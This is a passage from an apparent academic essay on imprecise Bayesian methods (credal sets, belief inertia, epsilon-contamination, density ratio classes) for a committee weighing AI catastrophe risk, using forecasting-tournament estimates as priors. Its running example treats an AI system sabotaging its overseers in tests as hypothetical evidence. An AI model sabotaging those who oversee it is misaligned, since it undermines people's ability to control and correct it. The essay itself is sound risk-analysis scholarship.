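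The tournament's forecasts cover only extinction, so they are lower bounds on priors for the danger hypothesis. An analyst who copies its zeros into the credal set may attribute to forecasters a certainty they never expressed.

### Whether people mean these numbers

Grilo supposes that the forecasters who answered 0 meant that the risk was astronomically low. That seems likely, especially in a survey where people think in whole percentages and write 0% for anything below half a per cent. But we still don't know what number they would have given if pressed. The difference between 0.4% and one in a billion matters a great deal to the committee, because evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 13 to favour restricting if the estimate were 0.4%, and about 53 million if it were one in a billion.

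The tournament organisers' experiment with college graduates suggests that many people have no stable answer at this level of detail. The organisers asked 912 graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, in per cent. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

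The fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million is also about 13.3 in log-odds, so the new question format lowered the median estimate by about the distance between the tournament's 5th and 95th percentiles.

The follow-up changed two things, the use of odds and the list of rare events, so it can't show which had the effect. A version with everyday examples, such as a die landing on five, would help separate them. It's also unclear which answer is distorted. Someone who sees a lightning strike and a future president on the list may feel that a sensible answer has to be in the millions, but a blank followed by a per cent sign similarly encourages answers between 1 and 99.

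Experts and superforecasters probably react less strongly to the odds format, because many of them already had settled views and superforecasters regularly work with small probabilities. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, the median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

Some very low figures do seem to be considered beliefs, so an analyst can't dismiss the whole lower tail as typing errors and rounding. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for existential risk from AI, put that risk at 0.00002% by 2070, or 1 in 5 million. At least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave an even lower figure for extinction by 2100.

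### The case for keeping them

The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that a credal set should contain every prior that is compatible with the evidence and no others. Levi holds a similar view, and Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, quotes his advice against reaching arbitrary conclusions: "It is preferable to remain in suspense." On this view, an analyst may drop an estimate only if the evidence rules it out, and no observation so far rules out either a one in a million chance of catastrophe or a 99.999999% chance.

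This principle addresses the practical worry that an analyst could determine the verdict by choosing the limits. The tournament's forecasts run from 0 to 92%. If the analyst keeps only those above 6%, restricting is the better choice under every remaining estimate, while keeping only those below 4% makes proceeding better under every one. In either case, the analyst could describe the discarded estimates as extreme.

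*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* adds that limits on the probabilities of single events imply strong opinions about combinations of events. In the paper's example, if the probability of heads on each coin toss can't exceed some ceiling below 1, a long enough run of heads must be almost impossible, even though nobody has any evidence against it. Limits on estimates of AI danger have the same effect. Suppose a cautious regulator requires every member of the credal set to assign at least a 1% chance of catastrophe to each powerful system. If there are 50 such systems and their risks are independent, every member must then put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 39% or more.

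### The case for dropping them

The objection to priors of 0 and 1 is that a person who holds one has stopped inquiring. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who described absolute certainty as "a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what". No evidence could change such a person's estimate, so all it can do in a robust analysis is block conclusions that the other estimates support.

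This argument doesn't apply to a prior of one in a million, which evidence could in principle change. A better objection to such a low prior is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has an argument that AI can't cause a catastrophe and allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a serious error. If they would put the danger at 1% without the argument, their overall probability can't be lower than 0.01% × 1%, which is one in a million. To defend a prior of 1 in 100 billion, they would have to trust their reasoning about an unprecedented technology far more than that. The same objection applies to an estimate of 99.999999%, which leaves a total chance of one in 100 million for all possible flaws in the case for doom.

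The lowest non-zero forecast in the tournament is about 95,000 times lower than the 5th percentile. If the lower end of the set has to include that forecast, one or a few people determine how strong the evidence must be before the committee can restrict. That much influence seems hard to justify when a different question format might have changed their answer by several orders of magnitude.

I think these objections are decisive against exact zeros and ones, and fairly strong against the most extreme of the rest.

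 They don't say where reasonable confidence ends, so an analyst who accepts them still has to choose a limit.

### Why banning extreme priors may not be enough

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* shows that evidence can fail to narrow a set's range even without extreme priors. His example is a coin of unknown bias. Each member of the committee has a probability distribution over the possible biases and revises it after every flip. Nobody has any evidence about the coin at first, so Joyce's rule admits every distribution, and the committee's probability of heads on the next flip runs from 0 to 1. The coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. The committee's range stays the same, even though this looks like excellent evidence that the coin is close to fair. For any number between 0 and 1, some member started with a distribution so lopsided that they now give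 heads exactly that probability.

Joyce accepts this result. He argues that people who know nothing about the coin also know nothing about how flips should change their opinions. He mentions one possible repair, removing members that rule out whole ranges of biases and members whose starting probability of heads lies outside some interval, such as 10% to 90%. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work, because for any sequence of flips and any number inside the interval, some remaining member will end up at that number.

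The proof uses beta distributions, which make a member behave as if they had already seen α heads and β tails. Such a member's probability of heads is

before the flips: α / (α + β)

after y heads in n flips: (α + y) / (α + β + n)

A member with α = 900 and β = 5,100 starts at 15%, well inside the permitted interval, and 500 heads in 1,000 flips raise their estimate only to 1,400/7,000, or 20%. Members with larger values of α and β hardly move at all, so the committee's range still covers 10% to 90% after the flips.

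The range stays wide here because some members don't update on the evidence, and such members can start from any prior. The same can happen with the danger hypothesis when members disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose some members give alarms from present-day sabotage tests a likelihood ratio of 1, treating them as irrelevant to the systems that might cause a catastrophe. If the set combines every prior from 1% to 20% with every ratio from 1 to 4, ten independent alarms raise the upper end to more than 99.999% and leave the lower end at 1%. Setting a floor of 1% on the priors doesn't prevent this, because a member with a ratio of 1 stays at its prior however many alarms there are.

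Vallinder then argues that the problem affects nearly every belief. Most accepted rules for priors are conditional. For example, if a person learns that an event has a 30% chance, they should believe in it to degree 30%. Before any evidence arrives, such rules allow the full range from 0 to 1 for every claim that could be true or false. If the set must contain everything compatible with the evidence, the range stays that wide until the evidence logically settles the claim. Vallinder concludes that defenders of credal sets should either admit that the initial set is largely subjective or add something to the framework, such as weights for the members. His argument makes it hard to apply "drop only what the evidence rules out" literally to AI danger, since a committee that did so would be unable to learn about almost anything.

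### Three replies

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that many very wide sets do learn. He describes each member by a starting probability of heads, γ, and a stubbornness, λ, which works like a number of imaginary earlier flips. After h heads in n flips, the member's probability of heads is

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

Bradley lets γ take any value between 0 and 1 and puts a maximum on λ. With a maximum of 10, 500 heads in 1,000 flips narrow the committee's range from 0%–100% to 49.5%–50.5%. With a maximum of 100, the same flips narrow it to 45.5%–54.5%. So for the coin, removing extreme starting points is neither enough to restore learning nor necessary for it. The maximum is still a choice, but Bradley thinks it can reasonably reflect how much risk of error a person will accept to learn quickly.

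This works because flips can refute an extreme view of a coin. A member with a tiny γ and a small λ is nearly certain that the coin almost never lands heads, and a few heads are enough to overturn that view. The danger hypothesis concerns a single outcome, and no comparable evidence is available for it. The example test raises an alarm 20% of the time even if the hypothesis is false, so an alarm can't refute any member's view. If the priors range from 0 to 1, they will still do so after the alarm, even if every member agrees on the likelihood ratio. Bradley's method could help a committee learn how often a particular model sabotages its overseers in repeated trials, but for the danger hypothesis the committee needs to limit the members' starting probabilities as well as their stubbornness.

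Moss thinks it is a mistake to look for rules about individual members, because some requirements apply only to the set as a whole. Philosophers already accept that a person with a single prior should be open to changing their mind, usually without deriving this from anything more basic. Moss applies the same requirement directly to the set, so on this view a set that can't learn is irrational even if each member is acceptable. Bradley points out that in his coin example, the limit on λ tests members one at a time and still ensures that the set can learn, so a rule about the whole set isn't always necessary.

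Moss's requirement rules out a set that contains both 0 and 1, but it doesn't identify which members to remove. One way to make it more specific is to require that evidence people could realistically obtain could lead the committee to either verdict. If the best feasible test has a likelihood ratio of 100 in either direction, the lower end must be above about 0.05% and the upper end below about 84%. These limits at least have a rationale, but they depend on the quality of the available tests and on the decision threshold, neither of which affects whether a belief is true. If the real danger is one in a million, this rule excludes the people who believe that, correctly, because nobody can build a test good enough to persuade them of the opposite.

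Smith would replace sets of priors with belief functions. A belief function divides one unit of belief among groups of possibilities, and some of it can stay uncommitted. With no evidence, the whole unit goes to "dangerous or safe", and neither possibility receives any belief of its own. In Smith's example, a test tube contains chemical X or Y, and a test identifies it correctly 90% of the time. If the test indicates X, 0.9 of the belief moves to X and 0.1 stays uncommitted. Inertia doesn't arise because there is no set of opposing priors.

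When the sabotage test, which is right 80% of the time, raises an alarm, Smith's method puts 0.8 on danger and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. This corresponds to a probability of danger between 80% and 100%, so at a threshold of 5%, a single alarm from a mediocre test would justify restricting AI development. Under ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the same alarm raises a prior of 2% to only 7.5%, since most alarms are false when danger is rare. Smith's method gives a high figure because it starts from no view about how likely the danger is. That may be right for an unlabelled test tube, but anyone who thinks the published estimates contain some information has to add them back as evidence and decide again what to do with the extreme ones.

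### Exclusion rules on the same data

The table shows how much the choice of rule matters by applying several rules to the tournament's forecasts, treated for illustration as priors for the danger hypothesis. The last two columns, calculated from Grilo's figures, give the likelihood ratio that would bring every member of the credal set to the same side of the 5% threshold.

| Rule | Resulting interval | Ratio for danger needed to restrict | Ratio for safety needed to proceed |
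|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every forecast | 0 to 92% | No ratio is enough | 220 |
| Ban only 0 and 1 | 1 in 100 billion to 92% | 5.3 billion | 220 |
| Drop zeros, then trim 5% from each end | 0.000094% to 37% | 56,000 | 11 |
| Floor of 0.1%, ceiling of 90% | 0.1% to 90% | 53 | 170 |
| Floor of 1%, ceiling of 50% | 1% to 50% | 5.2 | 19 |

Excluding only estimates of exactly 0 and 1 is the easiest rule to defend and achieves the least. Evidence could then produce a verdict that was impossible before, but that evidence would have to be five billion times more probable if AI is dangerous than if it is safe.

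Trimming by percentile stops a single outlier from setting a bound, and the analyst doesn't have to say which probabilities are unreasonable. But the result depends on whether the analyst trims before or after dropping the zeros. Trimming the lowest 5% of all 163 forecasts removes about eight, and seven of those are zeros, so the lower bound stays among the smallest non-zero answers. In the AI researchers' survey, trimming doesn't remove the zeros. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and the trimmed set still can't yield a verdict to restrict.

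Percentiles also depend on who took part. Repeated opinions shift the 5th percentile just as they shift a median. The tournament had three times as many superforecasters as AI experts, and a different mix would have moved both ends of the range. A percentile rule also ignores the reasons behind an estimate, so it discards a carefully argued outlier the same way it discards a typo.

A floor and a ceiling don't have these problems, but choosing them is openly a matter of judgment, which Joyce and Levi object to. The objection has less force if many different limits lead to the same verdict. In the example test, any floor below 1.3% combined with any ceiling above 17.4% leaves the committee undecided after either an alarm or silence. Analysts who prefer floors of 1%, 0.1% and one in a million can therefore use the test without settling their dispute. A floor of 2% changes the outcome, because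 every member would then favor restricting after an alarm. An analyst who chooses that floor needs to give the others a reason for excluding everyone between 1.3% and 2%.

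## Epsilon-contamination of a central estimate

A floor and a ceiling fix the ends of the credal set directly. An analyst can also start in the middle, by choosing the single prior they find most credible, the central estimate, and admitting every prior that is close enough to it. Epsilon-contamination is one of the two standard ways to define "close enough". Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, traces its use with sets of priors to the statistician Peter Huber in 1973. The class consists of all priors of the form

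π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the central estimate, q is some other prior and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst thinks possible. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, reads 1 − ε as confidence in π₀, which makes ε the share of trust that the analyst withholds from it. With ε = 0.1, the central estimate gets 90% of the weight. The other 10% goes to q, and because the analyst doesn't know which q is right, the set includes the result for every q they allow.

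### The interval for a yes-or-no claim

Suppose the central estimate gives the danger hypothesis a probability of p, and q gives it a probability of r. The mixed prior is then (1 − ε)p + εr. If the analyst allows any q at all, r can be anything from 0 to 1, so

lower probability = (1 − ε)p

upper probability = (1 − ε)p + ε

At the lower end of the credal set, the whole withheld share goes to someone certain of safety, and at the upper end it goes to someone certain of doom. Only these two members need updating when evidence arrives, because applying Bayes' rule to the extreme points of a credal set is enough to find the new bounds (Cozman 2013, *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*).

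In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For illustration, these two figures can serve as central estimates of the prior for the danger hypothesis. The table uses an ε of 0.1 and the earlier sabotage test, which shifts the odds by a factor of 4.

| | Central estimate 3% | Central estimate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2.7% to 12.7% | 0.34% to 10.3% |
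| Width in log-odds | 1.66 | 3.51 |
| After an alarm | 10.0% to 36.8% | 1.4% to 31.6% |
| After silence | 0.7% to 3.5% | 0.09% to 2.8% |

With the 5% threshold, the committee that builds its set around 3% can use the test to decide, restricting after an alarm and proceeding after silence. The committee that builds its set around 0.38% also proceeds after silence, but it is undecided after an alarm, even though its central estimate has risen only to 1.5%, still below the threshold.

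The two central estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the upper ends are close, at 12.7% and 10.3%. The upper end equals p + ε(1 − p), which is close to p + ε when p is small, so it depends almost entirely on ε. With ε = 0.1, even a central estimate of one in a million would give an upper end just above 10%. At a 5% threshold, any ε above 0.05 therefore prevents the committee from agreeing to proceed before it sees evidence, however low the central estimate is.

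Whether that is reasonable depends on what the withheld trust stands for. If it stands for the chance of an error in the reasoning behind the estimate, the upper end requires assuming that catastrophe is certain if the superforecasters are wrong, and hardly anyone believes that. Most people who distrust an estimate of 0.38% would replace it with something like 5% or 20%.

The class avoids belief inertia for a single claim. As long as p is strictly between 0 and 1 and ε is below 1, every mixture also gives the claim a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even when q is 0 or 1. Enough evidence can therefore move every probability in the set close to the same answer.

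### Stretching the set downwards

The lower end falls much more slowly than the upper end rises. An ε of 0.1 takes 3% down to only 2.7%, and halving it would take an ε of 0.5. To bring the superforecasters' 0.38% into a set centred on the experts' 3%, the analyst has to solve

(1 − ε) × 3% = 0.38%, so ε = 1 − 0.38/3 ≈ 0.87

The upper end is then 0.38% + 87.3%, or about 88%, so an analyst who only wanted to include the superforecasters' estimate has also included the view that disaster is nearly certain.

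In the other direction, a set centred on 0.38% reaches 3% with an ε of only about 0.026, and its lower end falls only to 0.37%. The ε needed to cover both medians is therefore very small or very large, depending on which one the analyst puts in the centre.

This happens because the class mixes probabilities. Sprungk (2020) points out in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* that every member lies within a distance ε of the central estimate, so no event's probability changes by more than ε. Around an estimate of 50%, an ε of 0.1 gives a modest interval of 45% to 55%, with a width of 0.40 in log-odds. Near zero, ten percentage points can be the difference between a negligible risk and an alarming one. Density ratio classes would treat increases and decreases alike, because they limit the change in the odds to a fixed factor.

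The formulas can also be solved for ε and the central estimate. Any interval from a to b is an epsilon-contamination class with ε = b − a and a central estimate of a/(1 − ε). For the interval from 1% to 20%, ε is 0.19 and the central estimate is about 1.2%. An analyst who describes that interval as 5% with a margin of error on each side is using some other class.

### Claims about an unknown rate

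Many safety questions are about how often something happens. Let θ be the rate at which an AI system sabotages its overseers in test scenarios, and let A be the claim that this rate is above 50%. The central estimate is now a whole distribution over possible rates, and q can be any other distribution. Huber found the exact bounds on the probability of A after the data arrive. In the form given by Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, with some symbols renamed, they are

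upper probability of A = (P + w × r(A)) / (1 + w × r(A))

lower probability of A = P / (1 + w × r(not A))

Here P is the probability of A after updating the central estimate alone, and w = ε/(1 − ε) is the withheld trust expressed as odds. The term r(A) is the probability of the data under the rate in A that best explains them, divided by their probability under the central estimate as a whole. The term r(not A) is the same ratio for the best rate outside A.

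Al-Labadi and Evans use a central prior equivalent to 5 earlier successes and 20 earlier failures, which gives an expected success rate of about 20%. They compare two possible results from 20 new trials, one with 3 successes and one with 17. If a "success" is an act of sabotage and ε is 0.1, Huber's formulas give the following intervals.

| | Before the trials | 3 sabotages in 20 | 17 sabotages in 20 |
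|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, central estimate alone | 0.08% | 0.0003% | 44% |
| Best rate's advantage over the central estimate | – | 1.42 | 46,396 |
| Interval for A | 0.07% to 10.1% | 0.0002% to 0.07% | 1.8% to 99.99% |

With three sabotages, about as many as the central estimate predicted, the committee agrees that a rate above 50% is very unlikely. The central estimate treated seventeen sabotages as nearly impossible, so that result creates what statisticians call a prior-data conflict, and the committee's interval then covers almost the whole range of possible values.

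The members at the two ends show how this happens. One assigns the withheld 10% to a rate of exactly 85%. Seventeen sabotages are 46,396 times as likely at that rate as under the central estimate, so Bayes' rule raises its weight from 10% to 99.98%. The other assigns the 10% to a rate of exactly 50%, which doesn't count as above 50%. The same result is about 208 times as likely at that rate as under the central estimate, so its weight rises to 96%. In both cases the central estimate has lost nearly all its influence, and the member's answer depends mostly on where it placed the withheld 10%.

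For the danger hypothesis, the set can widen because "above 50%" covers many rates, and members that spread probability differently over those rates differ on how strongly 17 sabotages support A. If all members had the same likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule would never change the width of the set.

The wide interval is reasonable, because a committee whose central estimate has just failed badly should be less sure of its conclusions. Al-Labadi and Evans recommend checking for a conflict between the prior and the data before reporting any conclusion. The low end of 1.8% seems wrong, however. A rate of exactly 50% would produce 17 or more sabotages in 20 trials only about once in 800 attempts, and the member of the set at that end still counts only because the central estimate fit the data even worse.

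More data can increase the influence of q. Sprungk finds that conclusions become more sensitive to small changes in the prior as the data become more informative. Going from 3 sabotages in 20 trials to 300 in 2,000 keeps the frequency at 15% but raises the best rate's advantage from 1.42 to about 10, and the largest weight q can reach from 14% to about 53%. Every member of the credal set then places the rate near 15%, so q's added influence matters only if the decision depends on a small difference, such as whether the rate is above or below 15%.

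### Limits on q

In most work on the class, researchers try to exclude implausible contaminations. Berger and Berliner consider restricting the contamination q to symmetric distributions with a single peak, or to distributions that leave the mixed prior with a single peak. Either restriction excludes priors that put a separate spike of belief on one distant value.

Sivaganesan's example shows how much a limit of this kind narrows the set. An analyst measures an unknown quantity with some error, and the central estimate puts it near 0. Every mixed prior must have its single peak at 0, with a cap on the peak's height, and ε is 0.1. The analyst calculates a range that should contain the quantity with 95% probability. If the measurement is 1, which fits the central estimate, the set's probability for that range runs from 94.5% to 95.1%. If the measurement is 3, it runs from 86.1% to 96.3%. A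 measurement that conflicts with the central estimate therefore still widens the set, but far less than when q can be anything.

Requiring q to be smooth isn't enough to limit the widening. Al-Labadi and Evans also tried smooth alternatives to the central estimate after 17 successes. One centred on a rate of 50% gave the result about 4,000 times the probability that the central estimate did. Another, which moved the expected rate only from 20% to 24%, gave it about 7 times the probability. Keeping q close to the central estimate does limit the widening in a case like this, but it also limits the committee's ability to recover from a bad central estimate.

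Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, ask the analyst to name some probabilities they are sure of and require q to match them. In their example, the analyst is confident that a quantity has a 25% chance of being below −0.954, a 50% chance of being between −0.954 and 0.954, and a 25% chance of being above 0.954. With ε at 0.2 and a measurement of exactly 0, the set's probabilities that the quantity is below 0 span 21 percentage points. Fixing one more probability, a 25% chance that the quantity lies between −0.954 and 0, cuts this to about 9 points. For AI danger, it is hard to find any such probability that people on both sides would accept.

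Priors can also be tested by what they predict. In *Applying Non-parametric Robust Bayesian Analysis to Non-Opinionated Judicial Neutrality*, Kadane, Moreno and colleagues sought a set of priors for a judge in an age discrimination case. They began with all single-peaked priors that were symmetric between the two sides, and found that 50% remained a possible answer whatever the data showed. They then required every prior to give each possible result at least some minimum probability, on the principle that a neutral judge shouldn't be too surprised by any evidence.

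Applying this requirement would have revealed the problem in the sabotage example before anyone ran a trial. The central estimate gave exactly 17 sabotages a probability of about 5 in a million, so it would fail any minimum above that. Mixing in a q that makes all 21 possible counts equally likely, with ε at 0.1, raises that probability to about 0.5%.

Limits on shape can't help with the danger hypothesis itself, because a yes-or-no claim has only two outcomes and so its prior has no peak or tails. The analyst can only limit r, the probability that q gives to danger. Published estimates are the natural source for this limit. Kovach describes an investor who takes a panel of experts' forecasts, and all mixtures of them, as her set of priors. In the contamination class, q would come from a panel like this, while π₀ remains the central estimate.

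Suppose the panel consists of the sceptical and concerned groups from the tournament's follow-up, with medians of 0.12% and 20%. For a central estimate of 3% and an ε of 0.1, the ends of the interval are

lower: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0.12% ≈ 2.7%

upper: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%

The whole interval now lies below 5%, and the committee agrees to proceed without running the test. If the panel also included the 25% median from the survey of AI safety leaders, the upper end would be 5.2% and the committee would be undecided. The decision therefore depends again on which estimates are included, though each estimate now has less influence. An estimate of 99% would raise the upper end only to 12.6%, whereas it would raise it to 99% if the interval ran from the lowest estimate to the highest.

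### Geometric contamination

The mixing itself can also change. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, compare the ordinary class with one that Gelfand and Dey introduced in 1991, in which the analyst multiplies powers of the two priors:

π = c × π₀^(1−ε) × q^ε

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no claim, c cancels from the odds, and taking logarithms gives

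log-odds of π = (1 − ε) × log-odds of π₀ + ε × log-odds of q

Geometric contamination averages log-odds, whereas ordinary contamination averages probabilities. Limits on q are essential because a q that is certain of danger or safety has infinite log-odds. Even a tiny ε would then make the mixture equally certain and bring back belief inertia.

When q is limited to the range from 0.12% to 20%, the geometric class reaches low estimates with a much smaller ε than the ordinary class does. The table shows the ε each class requires to include 0.38%, starting from a central estimate of 3%.

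| Class | ε needed to reach 0.38% | Upper end at that ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, any q | 0.87 | 88% |
| Ordinary, q from 0.12% to 20% | 0.91 | 18% |
| Geometric, q from 0.12% to 20% | 0.64 | 11% |

The width of the geometric set in log-odds is ε times the width of the range allowed for q, which here is 5.34. An ε of 0.1 gives a width of 0.53 and an interval from 2.2% to 3.7%.

When the unknown is a rate, whether ordinary or geometric mixing is more stable depends on the central estimate and q. Al-Labadi and colleagues measured how quickly the updated prior moves away from the updated central estimate as ε rises from 0, using data with 11 successes in 20 trials. When the central estimate treated all rates as equally likely and q concentrated on rates near 50%, the geometric class was less than half as sensitive as the ordinary one. When the central estimate already favoured low rates and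 q favoured them more strongly, the geometric class was about nine times as sensitive as the ordinary one. A set of priors about AI danger is more likely to resemble the second case, since most published medians are low.

### The value of ε

Statisticians have mostly chosen ε by convention. Sivaganesan uses 0.1 in his examples. Moreno and colleagues suggest starting with 0.1 for the middle of the prior and rising to 0.4 in its tails, because people are usually less sure about extreme values than about typical ones. In their example, allowing no contamination in the middle half and 0.5 in the tails gave a range of answers 13 points wide, compared with 21 points when they allowed 0.2 everywhere. They show that ε has to be the same everywhere if q can be any prior, so an analyst who wants to vary ε must fix some probabilities in advance.

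These conventions come from problems where the central estimate is a broad distribution over some measurable quantity. I see little reason to apply them to a single probability of 3%, where an ε of 0.1 raises the upper bound to 12.7%.

An analyst could instead choose an ε just large enough to cover a rival estimate of similar quality. But with the tournament's medians, ε would be 0.026 or 0.87, depending on which median is the central estimate. The analyst could also base ε on how often the source of the central estimate has been wrong, which requires a record of comparable forecasts.

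The choice matters less if the analyst asks how large ε can get before the verdict no longer holds. Kadane and colleagues describe how Greenhouse and Wasserman applied the class to clinical trials in 1995, allowing any q. As ε approaches 0, the bounds converge on the central estimate's answer, and as ε approaches 1, they spread to 0 and 1. Greenhouse and Wasserman concluded that doctors had been right to stop a cancer trial, but found the case for stopping a trial of ECMO, a form of artificial heart and lung support, less clear.

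For the danger hypothesis, the two formulas for the interval give the largest ε that keeps the committee unanimous. The table allows any q and again uses the 5% threshold and the sabotage test.

| | Central estimate 3% | Central estimate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Proceed, if ε is below 0.021 | Proceed, if ε is below 0.046 |
| After an alarm | Restrict, if ε is below 0.57 | Proceed, if ε is below 0.009 |
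| After silence | Proceed, if ε is below 0.15 | Proceed, if ε is below 0.17 |

Someone who starts from the experts' 3% estimate can withhold half their trust from it and still support restrictions after an alarm, but someone who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% can dismiss the same alarm only if they withhold less than 1% of their trust.

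## Density ratio classes, which bound the odds by a factor

Contamination shifts probabilities, so it widens the range around a low central estimate much further upwards than downwards. A density ratio class instead limits the factor by which the odds can move, which in the simplest form is the same in both directions. DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced these classes in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (1981), and Berger later gave them their present name.

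The analyst draws two curves over the possible values of an unknown θ, a lower bound l(θ) and an upper bound u(θ). Take any curve π(θ) that stays between them,

l(θ) ≤ π(θ) ≤ u(θ)

and rescale it so that its total probability is 1. The result is a member of the class. Multiplying both bounds by the same number changes nothing, because only relative sizes matter. When the lower bound is above zero everywhere, Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, show that the definition amounts to a limit on the ratio between any two values θ and θ′:

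l(θ)/u(θ′) ≤ π(θ)/π(θ′) ≤ u(θ)/l(θ′)

### One factor for a yes-or-no claim

For the danger hypothesis, θ has only two values, danger and safety. Suppose the central estimate gives them probabilities p and 1 − p, and its odds are o = p/(1 − p). Let the lower bound equal these probabilities and the upper bound equal k times them. The most worried member gives danger its upper weight, kp, and safety its lower weight, 1 − p. The least worried member does the reverse. So

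highest odds = kp/(1 − p) = o × k

lowest odds = p/(k(1 − p)) = o/k

In log-odds the interval extends by ln k on each side of the central estimate, and its width is 2 ln k.

The tournament's medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters again serve as illustrative priors. The odds at 3% are 8.1 times the odds at 0.38%, so a class centred on 3% needs a k of 8.1 to include 0.38%. With that k, the class also extends up to about 20%.

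| | Density ratio class | Contamination, any q |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 3%, reaching down to 0.38% | k = 8.1, interval 0.38% to 20% | ε = 0.87, interval 0.38% to 88% |
| Centred on 0.38%, reaching up to 3% | k = 8.1, interval 0.05% to 3% | ε = 0.026, interval 0.37% to 3% |

The same k works from either starting point, but the two values of ε differ by a factor of 33. To cut a probability to an eighth, contamination needs an ε of seven eighths, and all of that weight can go to a distribution that makes doom certain. A density ratio class that allows the odds to be divided by eight only has to allow them to be multiplied by eight as well. The difference arises entirely because the central estimate is low. Around 50%, an ε of 0.1 and a k of 1.22 both give a range of 45% to 55%.

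### Extreme estimates

If the central odds o are above 0 and finite, so are o/k and o × k for every finite k. No member of the class is therefore certain of safety or of doom, and enough evidence can make either action the better one under every member. In a contamination class, the view of a person who is certain of doom can make up as much as a share ε of a member's prior, but that person has no influence on a density ratio class.

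The set can include an estimate near 0 or 1, though not equal to either, but it then extends almost to the opposite extreme. With a starting estimate of 3%, including a prior of one in a million requires a k of about 31,000, and the set then runs up to 99.9%. Including an estimate of 99% requires a k of about 3,200, which lowers the bottom of the set to about 1 in 100,000.

A density ratio class excludes probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. I think this is an advantage, because the case against such estimates is strong and excluding them prevents belief inertia without a separate rule about zeros. But the class also excludes less extreme estimates, and stating only k can hide that choice. A k of 8.1 around 3% gives a range from 0.38% to 20%. This leaves out the sceptical group's median of 0.12% and the 25% median from the survey of AI safety leaders, although "within a factor of eight of the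 experts" sounds like a generous allowance for disagreement. Excluding estimates like these needs its own defence, and an analyst who publishes k should publish the two end probabilities beside it.

The general definition is less strict than the version with a single k. It allows a lower bound of zero for danger, which readmits a prior of 0 and the inertia that comes with it. It also allows unequal factors. Around 3%, odds factors of 26 downwards and 8.1 upwards give an interval from 0.12% to 20%, the medians of the sceptical and concerned groups. For a yes-or-no claim, any interval that stops short of 0 and 1 is a density ratio class for some choice of bounds, so the analyst's choice of factors determines whose estimates are excluded.

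### The choice of k

Rinderknecht, Borsuk and Reichert (2011), in *Eliciting density ratio classes*, propose a way to get the bounds from an expert who is unsure of exact probabilities. The expert states intervals, such as "the chance that the quantity is below 10 is between 20% and 40%", and ideally also suggests shapes for the two curves. The analyst then fits the smallest class that respects the stated intervals. The authors measure its size by the area under the upper curve divided by the area under the lower one, which equals k when the upper curve is k times the lower.

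A yes-or-no claim has no shapes to choose. The expert names the lowest and highest odds they would take seriously, a and b, and the analyst calculates

central odds = √(a × b), k = √(b/a)

For an expert who says "1% to 20%", a density ratio class gives a central estimate of 4.8% and a factor k of about 5.0. That fits the description "about 5%, give or take" far better than the central estimate of 1.2% from a contamination class.

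The surveys suggest a minimum for k, because changing the tournament's question from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity multiplied the median odds by between 4.4 and 5.7. An analyst who uses the median for one event as the prior for a different event and sets k at 2 is claiming more precision than the similarity of the questions justifies. Carefully converting the median into a prior for the danger hypothesis could justify a smaller k, but the analyst would have to make further guesses to do it.

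An analyst can also find the largest k at which the committee is still unanimous. The limits below use the 5% threshold and the sabotage test that shifts the odds by a factor of 4.

| | Central estimate 3% | Central estimate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Proceed, if k is below 1.7 | Proceed, if k is below 13.8 |
| After an alarm | Restrict, if k is below 2.4 | Proceed, if k is below 3.4 |
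| After silence | Proceed, if k is below 6.8 | Proceed, if k is below 55 |

After an alarm, the limits on k are 2.4 and 3.4, which make the two positions look about equally fragile, whereas the matching limits on ε, 0.57 and 0.009, made the second look far more fragile than the first. The decision is the same under both measures. A prior of about 1.3% reaches the threshold after one alarm, and each of the four limits marks the point at which the set first includes that prior. An ε of 0.57 and a k of 2.4 both lower 3% to 1.3%, although the first sounds like a great deal of distrust and the second like very little. Anyone who reports that a verdict is "robust" up to some value of ε or k should therefore translate that value into probabilities so that readers can judge the claim.

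### Updating and marginalising

Bayes' rule multiplies every prior curve by the same likelihood, p(y|θ). If a curve lies between l(θ) and u(θ) before the data arrive, the updated curve lies between l(θ) × p(y|θ) and u(θ) × p(y|θ), so the updated curves form another density ratio class.

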